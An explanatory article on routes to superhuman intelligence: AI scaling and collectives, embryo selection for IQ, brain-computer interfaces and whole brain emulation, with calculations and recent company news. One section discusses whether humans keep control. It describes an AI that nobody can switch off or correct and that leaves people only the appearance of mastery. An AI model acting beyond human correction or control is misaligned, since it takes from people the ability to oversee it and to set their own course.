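# Pathways to superhuman intelligence and whether humans can retain control through the transition

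## What is meant by greatly superhuman intelligence, and what routes to it have been proposed?

Superintelligence is general intellectual ability far beyond that of humans. Nobody has yet built a system with it. The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea an early scientific form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He expected people to build an "ultraintelligent" machine and such machines to design all later ones. Since then, writers have proposed other ways to exceed human intelligence. Biologists might improve the brain, or engineers might copy it into a computer. People might join themselves to machines, or form networks that are more intelligent than any single member. Of these routes, artificial intelligence (AI) has advanced furthest, and many of the largest AI organizations now aim to build human-level AI within the next decade.

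Nick Bostrom observed in *Superintelligence* (2009) that humans dominate the Earth because of their brains, not their muscles or teeth. If something else comes to think much better than humans do, whether they survive and keep control of their own affairs may depend on how it came about and what aims it has.

### What counts as superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI at roughly the human level. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI company Google DeepMind, places it at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. Today's models already outdo people at many things and fail at others, so the first AGI will be superhuman in many respects. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) has to be superhuman in almost every domain. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, do not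 qualify because each excels in only one.

How far the system must surpass people is a matter of definition, and the bar has risen. Good required a machine that could far surpass "any man however clever". In a longer 2014 book, also called *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom required an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest, according to the online study guide *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*. Genewein and colleagues compare the machine with an entire research field or a large corporation. Their ASI would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology and knowledge of 2010, and it would finish perhaps ten times sooner.

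The test specifies 2010 technology because people with good enough tools could match any machine by first building a superintelligence and then giving it the problem. Ten years with 2010 technology would not be enough to do that. The DeepMind group also considered a different test, under which superintelligence begins where adding a large group of people to the machine no longer improves its results. They set it aside because it might be a much higher bar and because it wrongly suggests that people would be obsolete, when they would still be needed to produce results that people find worthwhile.

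A machine that far surpassed every individual genius would meet Good's definition, but ten thousand experts working together might still outperform it. Two observers could therefore agree on all the facts about a system and still disagree about whether it was superintelligent, if they used different definitions.

Behind the informal bar stands a formal measure, which Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, both co-authors of the DeepMind report, published in 2007:

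Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the system under test, and μ runs over every computable environment, each with its own task. V is the total reward the system can expect to collect in μ. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes μ, so simple environments count for more. Hutter's idealized agent, AIXI, attains the highest possible score, but no computer can run it. The human level has no special status on this scale, which is one reason to doubt that progress must stop there. Nobody can compute the score exactly for a real system, and real systems are better at some tasks than others, so the formula does not show where a given model stands.

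### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom's 2014 book distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. His example, which appears in *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), is a brain copied into a computer. At ten thousand times normal speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in a working day. These figures come from multiplying the time spent by the speedup, so four hours at ten thousand times normal speed equals about four and a half years of unbroken work.

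The EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* defines a collective superintelligence as many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing thinking system across many general domains. A possible example is the fully automated corporation that Genewein and colleagues describe, in which an AI chief executive could talk with every employee and would need few layers of management. Collectives do best on jobs that split into parts. In an example from the study guide *Superintelligence 5*, someone who thinks ten times faster will find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side will find it only a little sooner than one person would.

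The EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* defines the term as a system at least as fast as a typical human mind but qualitatively much more intelligent. The usual example is the gap between people and other animals. A chimpanzee could not follow a proof, however long it had. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge had made much the same distinction in *Technological Singularity* (1993), calling fast thinking "weak superhumanity" and reserving "strong superhumanity" for something deeper. He asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed, and doubted that a thousand years of a dog's life would produce any human insight.

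Speed and numbers might be enough for superintelligence, even without minds of higher quality than ours. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level AIs, each running orders of magnitude faster than today, would amount to ASI. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind would reach human insight however fast it ran. Speed cannot supply an ability that a mind lacks altogether, but this objection is weaker for human minds, which do not have the dog's gaps. A few centuries of ordinary human thought took science from Newton to quantum mechanics, so fast human-level minds could make a lot of progress before they needed to be a different kind of mind.

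Current AI may be unable to reach the quality form at all. Alexander Lerchner, who also co-wrote the DeepMind report, proposes an "abstraction barrier", in which systems that learn mainly from human writing adopt human concepts and may be unable to form new ones. According to the report, a modern model trained on as much text as today's, but all of it from before Newton, would be highly unlikely to reason its way to general relativity. The example is suggestive, but people starting from pre-Newtonian knowledge also needed new mathematics and generations of measurements to get there. If Lerchner is right, a single AI might surpass people only in speed and memory, while a large collective of such AIs could still qualify as greatly superhuman.

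Bostrom argues that the forms of superintelligence differ in what they can do immediately but could eventually achieve the same things, because each could build the others.

### The proposed routes

Good had one route in mind, in which designers would first have to understand more about the human brain or human thought and then build a machine that would probably contain vast artificial neural circuitry. Once this machine could design machines better than people could, it would design still better ones, in what he called an intelligence explosion. People would then need to invent nothing more, provided that the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

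Vinge widened the list to four: computers that become superhumanly intelligent, large computer networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. He called the network and interface routes intelligence amplification and thought they were very likely easier than pure AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in people. He also said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. So far AI has advanced faster than any method of changing the brain, which counts against his view that amplification would be easier but does not yet contradict his dates.

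Bostrom's five routes of 2014 add whole brain emulation, scanning a brain in enough detail to run a working model of it on a computer. *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom’s Superintelligence*, an online diagram guide, reports his view that AI and emulation can lead to full superintelligence, biological improvement may lead to a weak form, and brain-computer interfaces are unlikely to lead to either.

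| Route | Good, 1965 | Vinge, 1993 | Bostrom, 2014 | Genewein and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | A machine that designs better machines | Superhuman computers | Artificial intelligence | Scaling; new paradigms; recursive improvement |
| Copied brains | – | – | Whole brain emulation | – |
| Improved brains | – | Biological improvement | Biological cognition | – |
| People joined to computers | – | Intimate interfaces | Brain-computer interfaces | – |
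| Networks | – | Computer networks with their users | Networks and organizations | Collectives of AI agents |

Vinge and Bostrom both drew confidence from the number of routes they listed, since if one fails, another may work. A reader objected in the discussion beneath *SRG 4*, another part of the study guide, that the paths are few and not independent. The objection has force because three of Vinge's four routes depend, by his own account, on better computer hardware. A halt in hardware progress would have blocked all three.

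The DeepMind list starts later, at AGI, and gives four routes beyond it. Developers could scale up current methods with more computing power, larger models and more data. They could find a new paradigm, such as a different architecture or a way to learn from far less data, though nobody can forecast such a discovery. Many AGI agents could form a group that is more capable than any one of them, either by deliberate design or through something like a market. Or AI could take over more and more of the research that improves AI. It is uncertain how far each route would go, and forecasters have a historical record to extrapolate only for scaling.

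On all four DeepMind routes, the superhuman thinker is a machine or a group of machines. This matters for control because people have to direct it from outside, whereas the thinker is a person on Vinge's interface and biological routes and includes people as components on his network route. The human routes are missing from the DeepMind list partly because Genewein and colleagues ask what happens after human-level AI exists, and they do not argue that those routes would fail.

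The human routes may matter even if none of them reaches superintelligence. *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence* shows more intelligent people and better organizations speeding up work on both AI and brain emulation. A treatment that made scientists modestly more able, for example, could lead to superintelligent AI sooner. An incomplete attempt to copy a brain could teach engineers enough to build "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows the brain's methods without reproducing any particular person. In turn, Bostrom expected a superintelligence to develop human enhancement and brain emulation quickly.

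Machine routes similarly affect one another. More computing power lets a company run a larger collective of agents, and if those agents discover more efficient algorithms, the same computers can run even more agents. If scaling stalls, researchers have a stronger reason to look for a new paradigm. Forecasting each route separately will miss these effects.

### What digital minds gain from computing power, and what binds them

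An AI is code and data, so its operators can copy it, pause it, move it and speed it up. Genewein and colleagues list six advantages over biological minds that grow with computing power:

- **Input and output:** today's language models can already take in several books within seconds.
- **Thinking speed:** each step can run faster, or many lines of thought can run at once.
- **Memory:** working memory can be far larger than a person's, and current systems have memorized large parts of the internet.
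- **Change of hardware:** an AI can move to a better computer, perhaps while it is running.
- **Copying:** a copy keeps everything the original has learned, whereas every human student starts from the beginning.
- **Shared experience:** identical systems can pool the adjustments that learning makes to their internal settings, so that all of them benefit from what one has met.

These advantages could grow quickly. The DeepMind group estimate that each year hardware improves about 1.5-fold for the same money, spending on it grows 2.5-fold, and algorithms become three times as efficient. Together, these would raise effective compute roughly tenfold a year, or ten-billionfold over a decade, though the group stress that each factor is uncertain. Even if spending stopped growing, their figures imply that the cost of running a given AI would fall at least fourfold a year, or about a millionfold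 in ten years. Biology keeps some advantages. Analog computation, which brains use, could in principle need less energy than digital computation, and the computer scientist Neil Lawrence argues that people form deep abstractions because they can take in and communicate so little information.

Other limits, from physics and mathematics, hold for every intelligence, however much computing power it has. No signal travels faster than light. Erasing one bit of information requires at least kT ln 2 of energy, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, and a finite space with finite energy can hold only a finite amount of information. Gödel proved that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic can neither prove nor disprove some arithmetical statements. Turing proved that no single program can determine whether every other program will eventually stop. Many problems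 that a computer could solve in principle appear to need more steps in the worst case than any computer could carry out, although approximate methods often do well in practice.

More ordinary constraints would probably matter sooner. Organisms, economies and the weather run in real time, so experiments on them cannot be sped up where no simulation is precise enough. Factories need time, energy and materials. Measurements are never perfectly precise, which limits prediction. A superintelligence would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful, but these limits still allow abilities far above the human level. They do not settle whether it could do any particular thing, such as "cure" ageing.

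### Survival, control and agency

Whether such a change would go well for people involves separate questions about survival, control and agency. Survival means that humans continue to exist. Control means that people can set an AI's aims, correct it and stop it. Agency means that people make the decisions that shape their own lives and societies.

Vinge wrote that physical extinction might not be the scariest possibility, and pointed to the different ways people treat animals. Even in his most hopeful scenario, people who stay unaltered might live very well but would control nothing. They would be treated kindly and perhaps given only "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves".

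Control and agency can also exist separately. If one government or company commanded a superintelligence, people would control it, but most people might have no say in what it did. An AI that nobody could switch off might still leave people free to run their own towns and lives, but only for as long as its aims allowed. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a November 30, 2026 statement by the company's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, lists individual agency, freedom and humanity's control over its own future as things to preserve. Altman and Brockman also distinguish control from alignment, the degree to which an AI's aims match what its developers or users intend. They warn that even a perfectly aligned AI may be beyond human control if it is vastly beyond human understanding. Such an AI could keep people safe and content but leave them unable to correct it if they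 came to want something else.

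## How much can human brains be improved?

Parents can already pay to have embryos selected by their DNA, which is a weak form of biological improvement. Stronger genetic methods are still only proposals. Brain implants help people with paralysis but have not made anyone more intelligent. Researchers usually express gains in IQ points, on a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15. IQ is an imperfect proxy for the ability to do original research, but it is the measure geneticists have the most data on.

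### Choosing among embryos

Embryo selection adds a step to in vitro fertilization (IVF). A clinic fertilizes several eggs, lets the embryos grow for a few days and taksome cells from each. A laboratory then extracts the DNA, copies it and reads its sequence. Michigan Public's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026) reports that technicians at the company Herasight also process blood or saliva from the parents. Software turns each embryo's sequence into scores for diseases and traits, and the parents decide which embryo to transfer to the womb.

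An embryo's polygenic score for a trait such as intelligence is the sum of the estimated effects of the genetic variants it carries. Thousands of variants affect such a trait, each very slightly. Geneticists estimate the size of each effect by comparing the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of people. Most of this work is ordinary statistical regression, as The Infinitesimal's *Genomic prediction of IQ is modern snake oil* explains.

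How much parents can gain depends on the number of embryos, how much they differ and how well the score predicts. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, analyzed the method when nobody yet sold it for intelligence. The expected advantage over an embryo picked at random is:

Gain = E(n) × σ × r

E(n) is the expected maximum of n random draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. For ten draws it is about 1.54. σ is the standard deviation of genetic potential among one couple's embryos, and r is the correlation between an embryo's score and its true genetic value.

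Shulman and Bostrom took σ, the standard deviation of genetic differences in IQ among children of the same parents, to be 7.5 points. That value follows if genes account for half of the variance in IQ and half of this genetic variance occurs among such siblings, because √(½ × ½ × 15²) = 7.5. With perfect prediction, selecting the best of ten embryos would raise the child's expected IQ by 1.54 × 7.5, or about 11.5 points. If the score used to rank the embryos correlates only 0.4 with their true genetic value, the expected gain is about 4.6 points.

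| Embryos | E(n) | Gain with perfect prediction | Gain if r = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 points | 1.7 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 8.7 points | 3.5 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 points | 4.6 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 points | 7.5 points |

Each extra embryo adds less than the one before. Going from ten to a hundred raises the gain by only 63%, and few couples have even ten. EuroFertile's *Polygenic Embryo Screening (PGT-P)*, an online guide for patients, puts the average at four or five. The best-scoring embryo may also fail to implant, in which case the parents have to use the next one.

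### What companies sell, and how well it predicts

Several American companies now sell polygenic screening of embryos. Orchid Health calculates only health risks. Herasight also predicts height, longevity and IQ, and Nucleus Genomics adds traits such as eye color and left-handedness. Screening can cost as much as $50,000, plus thousands more for IVF. By May 2026, according to Michigan Public, the companies said that they had scored thousands of embryos for hundreds of prospective parents and that dozens, possibly hundreds, of screened babies had been born.

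Nucleus presented new models in September 2026. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reports that the company expects an average difference of 14.3 IQ points between the highest and lowest scores among ten embryos. Parents would gain only half of that, about 7.2 points, because an embryo picked without the test would on average score midway between the two. Herasight claimed a gain of six to nine points when it entered the market, as Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* recounts, and called Nucleus's predictions misleading and unreliable.

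The Nucleus figure fits the formula. The company tested its model on about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry in the UK Biobank, a British health database. The model explained about 19% of the variation in cognitive ability within families, which means its predictions had a correlation of 0.44 with measured ability. Measured IQ varies more among siblings than genetic potential does, with a standard deviation of about 10.6 points if siblings' scores correlate at 0.5. Multiplying 1.54 by 10.6 and 0.44 gives 7.2 points.

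Even with an average gain of 7.2 points, the result for any one child is very uncertain. On the same assumptions, the top-scoring embryo of ten would grow up to have a higher IQ than a randomly chosen sibling only about 70% of the time. Nobody has followed screened children long enough to check this, so the evidence comes from adults who grew up decades ago.

Better statistics alone cannot raise the gain much further. Gwern Branwen's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, an online analysis using data from 2016 and 2017, estimated that common variants account for at least a third of the variance in intelligence scores, which puts the upper limit at nine points for the best of ten embryos. If Nucleus's figures are right, its model has already reached four-fifths of that limit. Rare variants and better intelligence tests could raise the limit somewhat.

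Embryo selection depends on how accurately a polygenic score predicts differences within a family, and this accuracy is lower than in the general population. Parents who carry variants associated with high test scores also tend to provide different homes and schools, so a polygenic score partly predicts the child's upbringing. Embryos of one couple would share that upbringing, so this part of the prediction doesn't help choose among them. Estimates of how much accuracy cognitive scores lose within families range from about an eighth to about a half. The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* makes the related argument that predicting IQ is considerably more complicated in embryos than in adults.

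In September 2026 the National Advertising Division, a self-regulatory body for US advertising, found that Nucleus had overstated how accurately it predicts disease risk, height, IQ and eye color, according to The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026). The company's evidence did not show that it could identify which embryo would have the highest IQ as an adult. Nucleus disagreed and said it would appeal. The ruling is compatible with a modest average gain in IQ, because a score can do better than chance and still usually fail to identify the best of ten embryos.

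### Ancestry, side effects and access

Doctors' organizations oppose the practice on wider grounds. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM, 2025) concluded that polygenic screening is not ready for clinical use, even for disease. Its ethics committee's *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2026) places selection for intelligence outside the scope of reproductive medicine. Researchers are less united, and Porneso's *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (2026) describes their disagreement over what the companies promise.

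One problem is that most of the data in DNA databases comes from adults of Western European origin. The variants in a score often don't affect the trait themselves but lie near others that do, and which variants occur together differs between populations. A cognitive score built from European data can therefore lose a third or more of its predictive power in people of African or East Asian descent. Parents from these groups would pay the same for a smaller gain.

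Side effects are harder to judge. Many genes influence several traits, which geneticists call pleiotropy, so parents who select for one trait may unknowingly change another. Susan Klugman, a former president of the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics, told Michigan Public that parents might pick an embryo prone to a disease that the test misses. So far, people with high cognitive scores appear to have slightly better health on average. But the samples of siblings are too small to rule out rare harms, and stronger selection could reveal effects that can't be seen when the gain is only a few points.

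Insurers do not cover the screening, and the ASRM committee expects it to widen inequalities in health care. D'Agostino (2026), in *Optimized Offspring*, observes that some families are already buying a potential genetic advantage that others cannot afford. The gains now available are smaller than the ordinary differences between siblings. Inequality would be a much more serious concern with methods that added 50 points.

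### Iterated selection and gene editing

A single round of selection can give parents only the best embryo they happen to produce. Iterated embryo selection would remove this limit. A laboratory would take stem cells from a high-scoring embryo, turn them into eggs or sperm, combine these with cells from another high-scoring embryo, and select again among the resulting embryos. Each round might take months instead of the decades a human generation takes. Five rounds at 4.6 points each would add 23 points if every round worked equally well. Later rounds would probably work less well, because selection reduces genetic variation and reshuffling the DNA separates the variants in the score from the ones that affect the trait.

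Biologists have bred mice from eggs grown out of stem cells, but an essential step is still missing for humans. Sperm and eggs carry chemical marks that control which genes are active, and an embryo without the right marks will not develop into a healthy child. Researchers do not fully understand which pattern of marks is needed, or how to produce it in a lab-grown cell. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, writing as TsviBT in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, calls getting these marks right the main bottleneck for every strong method that changes what a child inherits.

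Gene editing would change the DNA directly. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited at a single gene to try to make them resistant to HIV. Intelligence depends on thousands of variants, so an editor would have to change many sites in one cell without damaging the rest of its DNA. Researchers would also have to know which variants cause differences in intelligence, because editing a variant that is merely inherited alongside a causal one achieves nothing. Selection doesn't require that knowledge, since a child usually inherits neighboring variants together. Many countries ban the editing of embryos for reproduction. The Center for Genetics and Society (2026), an advocacy group, reported that some embryo researchers nevertheless see potential in it.

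Benson-Tilsen's target is far beyond what any enhancement now sold can achieve. He wants many people with abilities seven standard deviations above average (105 IQ points), because he believes only such people could make advanced AI safe. In a normal distribution, about one person in a trillion reaches that level. Roughly a hundred billion people have ever lived, so probably no one has ever reached it by chance.

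Benson-Tilsen calculates that existing scores could take genetic methods about halfway. Published scores explain more than 12% of the variance in IQ, which corresponds to a correlation of about one-third. If a laboratory raised an embryo's score by ten standard deviations, the child's expected IQ would rise by about a third as much, or 50 points. This assumes that effects measured among ordinary people keep adding up far outside the observed range. The calculation also uses the scores' accuracy in the general population, which is higher than their accuracy within families. Benson-Tilsen labels the table comparing his methods "made-up numbers".

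Evolution also gives reason to doubt that intelligence can be raised easily. If a simple change made people more intelligent without drawbacks, it would probably have evolved already. Benson-Tilsen accepts this principle but lists several exceptions. For instance, evolution has not removed all the slightly harmful mutations that people carry, and a brain's higher energy use would have been a handicap when food was scarce but would hardly matter now. The argument is strongest against pills and other simple treatments. He dismisses stimulants, brain training and better sleep as too weak to produce exceptional minds.

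Editing the brain cells of adults would avoid the problems of creating a child. But editing tools are hard to deliver to the brain and can damage DNA, and many of the relevant genes have their effect before adulthood. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic upper estimate is a gain of two or three standard deviations in intelligence. He also considers transplanting more than a hundred million laboratory-grown neurons into a brain, which would require risky surgery and a way to integrate the new tissue with the old. So far researchers have tried transplants only on a smaller scale, to repair damage.

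### What brain-computer interfaces do now

A brain-computer interface passes signals directly between a brain and a computer. Elon Musk founded the best-known company, Neuralink, in 2016. It places a device in the skull and uses a surgical robot to insert flexible threads of electrodes into the brain. Software converts the brain activity that accompanies an intended movement into commands, such as moving a cursor. Silverman reported in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that more than 30 people have taken part in Neuralink's studies. The implant lets paralyzed people operate digital devices but does not restore movement, sensation or natural speech.

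In November 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration allowed Neuralink to begin a "pivotal" trial in people with ALS, a disease that progressively paralyzes the body (Dent, 2026, *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*). A pivotal trial is the late stage that can support an application to sell a device. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* page also lists an active study on decoding words from brain activity and a planned one on restoring sight. Merge Labs, a younger company that OpenAI's Sam Altman co-founded, hopes to use molecules and ultrasound to communicate with neurons without placing electrodes in brain tissue.

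University researchers have led the work on speech. In 2023 a Stanford team used a brain implant to decode the attempted speech of a woman with ALS at 62 words a minute, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation. *Brain implants are beginning to move from science fiction into clinical trials* (Moran, 2026) reports that by August 2026 people were using such implants at home at speeds approaching natural conversation. Neuralink reported in 2024 that its first participant, Noland Arbaugh, had controlled a cursor at about 8 bits per second, where one bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options.

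All these systems restore an ability that healthy people already have. Musk hopes to go further and merge humans with machines, an idea Vance explores in *The Merge*.

### Whether a faster channel would help

Bostrom argued in his 2014 book that a faster connection between brain and computer would not make a healthy person much more intelligent. The eye already sends the brain nearly ten million bits per second, and a large part of the brain is specialized for interpreting them. Understanding the information is the slow step, and a cable into the brain would not speed it up. A healthy person can also get most of the benefits of a computer from a screen and keyboard, without surgery.

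*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), by the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, estimates that conscious human behavior runs at about 10 bits per second, although the senses take in around a billion. A fast typist, for example, produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit. Zheng and Meister found similar rates in speech, video games and memory contests. On this estimate, Arbaugh's implant was already close to the limit, and most of the capacity of a channel a thousand times faster would go unused.

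Critics reply that the figure of 10 bits per second counts only the brain's final choices. A person balancing on rough ground or handling a tool processes far more information than that, mostly unconsciously. An implant could use some of this capacity, for instance to control a robotic arm with many joints. The brain as a whole is therefore not slow, but this offers less hope for faster thinking, because deliberate reasoning is the part that Zheng and Meister found to be slow.

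In a different reply, Benson-Tilsen proposes connecting distant regions of one brain, or two people's brains, and letting the neurons learn to use the new links. Long-range wiring takes up about half of the human brain but only about a tenth of a rodent's, which suggests that it matters for intelligence. He agrees with Bostrom that linking a brain to a computer promises little, since nobody knows how to write software that would transform neural signals in ways useful for thought.

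Such a device would probably need more than a million connections, but current implants have fewer than ten thousand. Electrodes also tend to kill more neurons than they record, so adding more of them does more damage. Neuralink received a patent on a possible solution in November 2026. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) describes neurons that are grown outside the body and extend into the brain after a surgeon lays them on its surface. A camera or electrodes would read their activity, and light would send signals back. A patent does not show that the method works in people, and even with a gentler interface, researchers would still have to show that extra connections improve thinking.

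### The generational delay

Any method that starts with an embryo takes effect only after the child grows up. If parents choose an embryo in December 2026, the child would be born in 2027 and start a research career between about 2047 and 2057. Iterated selection and embryo editing would take longer, because scientists first have to make them work safely. If AI developers reach human-level AI within the decade they are aiming for, even the first selected children will still be at school. Benson-Tilsen accepts the delay. He thinks there is probably enough time, and that slowing AI down helps only if people have a way to use the time they gain.

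The number of children matters as well as the date. A small rise in a group's average IQ has a larger effect at the extremes. If the average rises by 7.2 points, about four times as many members will have an IQ above 145. But the groups are tiny. Among 300 children of otherwise average parents, such a rise would increase the expected number above 145 from 0.4 to about 1.7. Many of the parents now paying for screening also choose mainly for health.

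## Could a human brain be copied into a computer?

Whole brain emulation would copy the brain of an adult who already has an education and a career, which would avoid the wait for a child to grow up. Nobody can do this yet. Biologists have complete wiring diagrams only of very small brains, and no computer model reproduces all of even a worm's behavior.

The standard plan comes from *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), which distinguishes an emulation from a simulation. A simulation reproduces what a system does, while an emulation also reproduces the internal processes that make the system do it. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model that has learned from someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, the model would probably invent an answer. An emulation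 of the writer's brain would either recall the event or report that it could not.

### Scanning, translating and running

The first stage, scanning, destroys the brain. Technicians preserve the dead tissue with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometers thick (a nanometer is a millionth of a millimeter) and photograph every slice, usually with an electron microscope. The images must show details about 5 nanometers across, because the thinnest nerve fibers are about 50 nanometers wide.

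In the second stage, software turns the images into a model. It aligns the slices, traces each neuron from slice to slice, finds the synapses (the junctions where neurons pass signals) and estimates how each part behaves. People then correct the tracing errors. In the third stage, the model runs on a computer, connected to a simulated body and surroundings. Simulating the body and surroundings takes far less computing power than simulating the brain.

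In principle, engineers could copy a brain this way without understanding how it thinks, provided they knew every relevant part and how the parts affect one another. This depends on an assumption Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, that details below some size make no difference to the larger pattern. Software can imitate an old computer without tracking the electric currents in its chips, for example, because only the ones and zeros matter. Turbulent fluids have no such cutoff, and if brains have none either, emulation will not work.

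### How much detail a copy needs

Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven possible levels of detail, from broad functional modules down to quantum physics. These are their estimates for six of the levels, for a human brain running at normal speed:

| Level | What the model tracks | Storage (terabytes) | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population model | Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10¹⁵ |
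| Spiking network | The firing of each neuron and the state of each synapse | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ |
| Electrophysiology | Also voltages and currents within each neuron | 10,000 | 10²² |
| Metabolome | Also concentrations of signaling chemicals and other small molecules | 10⁶ | 10²⁵ |
| Proteome | Also proteins and the activity of genes | 10⁷ | 10²⁶ |
| Single molecules | The position and speed of every molecule | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ |

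The computing estimate grows because a finer model has more parts and often has to update them more frequently. At the level of electrophysiology, the model divides the brain's neurons into 10¹⁵ compartments. Each compartment needs about 1,000 operations per step, and the model takes 10,000 steps per second, for a total of 10²² operations per second. Adding the chemistry requires ten times as many compartments and about a hundred substances in each, so the computation increases a thousandfold.

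At a 2007 workshop in Oxford, most experts thought that an emulation would need a level of detail somewhere between the spiking network and the metabolome. Emulating the metabolome would take ten million times as much computing power as emulating the spiking network. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century if electrophysiology is enough. In 2022, supercomputers passed 10¹⁸ operations per second, the estimated requirement for a spiking network. Zanichelli and colleagues now see memory and the links between processors as the main hardware limits, but consider the shortage of biological data a more fundamental limit.

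### From a worm to a cubic millimeter of mouse

In 1986 the biologist John White and colleagues published the first wiring diagram, or connectome, of a whole nervous system. They mapped *C. elegans*, a worm one millimeter long with about 300 neurons and 10,000 synapses. The work took about 15 years, much of it spent tracing by hand.

The first complete connectome of an adult fly's brain did not appear until 2024. It maps 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses in a female fruit fly (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, 2024). Software traced the neurons, and people spent 33 person-years correcting the result (Mineault, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, 2026). In September 2026 biologists added a map of a male fly with 166,700 neurons. This one includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord (UKRI, *World-first map of a male fly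 brain a win for neuroscience*, 2026).

Researchers have mapped only fragments of mammalian brains. A map published in 2025 covers a cubic millimeter of mouse visual cortex, or 0.2% of the mouse's brain, and contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. People have checked only a small fraction of those neurons. Another team has imaged a similar volume of human cortex, which is less than a millionth of the whole brain.

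The cost of mapping has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the worm to roughly $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 each, the 70 million neurons of a mouse would cost $7 billion and the 86 billion neurons of a human $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are harder to trace. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, reached a similar figure for the mouse, which Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* gives as $200–300 million for imaging and another $7–21 billion for human correction.

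AI is now reducing the larger of these two costs. Zanichelli and colleagues report that with the latest tracing software, correcting the tracing of a cubic millimeter of brain costs about as much as imaging it. If the same held for a whole mouse brain, the total would fall to around half a billion dollars. The images would fill about an exabyte (a million terabytes), and images of a human brain would fill at least 2,000 times as much. Researchers expect the mouse map to take another 10 to 15 years, according to MIT's McGovern Institute. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human emulation a few decades away.

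### What a wiring diagram leaves out

Forty years after White's map, researchers still cannot reproduce the worm's full behavior. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, has built a virtual worm that crawls but does not learn or find its way by smell.

A connectome shows which neurons connect and through how many synapses. Mineault points out that it does not show how strong each synapse is, how long a signal takes to cross it, or how readily each neuron fires. A connection with two strong synapses may therefore matter more than one with ten weak synapses, even though it would look less important in the connectome.

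The diagram also omits most of the brain's chemistry. Neurons release substances that spread beyond the synapse and change how whole circuits respond, and the worm has more than 300 small proteins of this kind. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues used light to activate the worm's neurons and watched how the others responded, measuring 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often differed from what the wiring predicted, because some traveled outside the synapses.

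Learning rules are missing too. A brain changes its synapses as it learns, but a scan captures only one moment. Without the rules for those changes, a copied person might remember the past but be unable to form new memories.

Recording living brains could fill some of these gaps, but nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once, and the best figure for the worm is about half. In mammals, physical limits will probably rule out complete recordings for the foreseeable future. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore propose to work out in small animals how a neuron's behavior follows from its structure, then apply the result to larger brains that people can scan but not fully record. The result may not transfer well, because flies have nearly the same wiring as one another, whereas learning shapes much more of what a mammal's cortex does.

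### The virtual flies of 2026

Wiring alone can still explain a surprising amount. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model of the fly's brain in which every neuron had identical properties. They set the strength of each connection based on its number of synapses and adjusted only one constant for the whole brain. Even so, the model reproduced parts of the circuits for feeding and grooming.

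In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected this model to a virtual body. In its video, the virtual fly walks toward food, stops to clean dust off its antennae and then eats. According to the company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), every 15 milliseconds the program feeds sensory signals into the brain model, reads a few of the neurons that lead to the body and converts their activity into commands such as turning or walking forward. Separate software, trained to imitate real flies, moves the legs. The team chose by hand how strongly each neuron affects movement, and the model has almost no learning, hunger or hormones.

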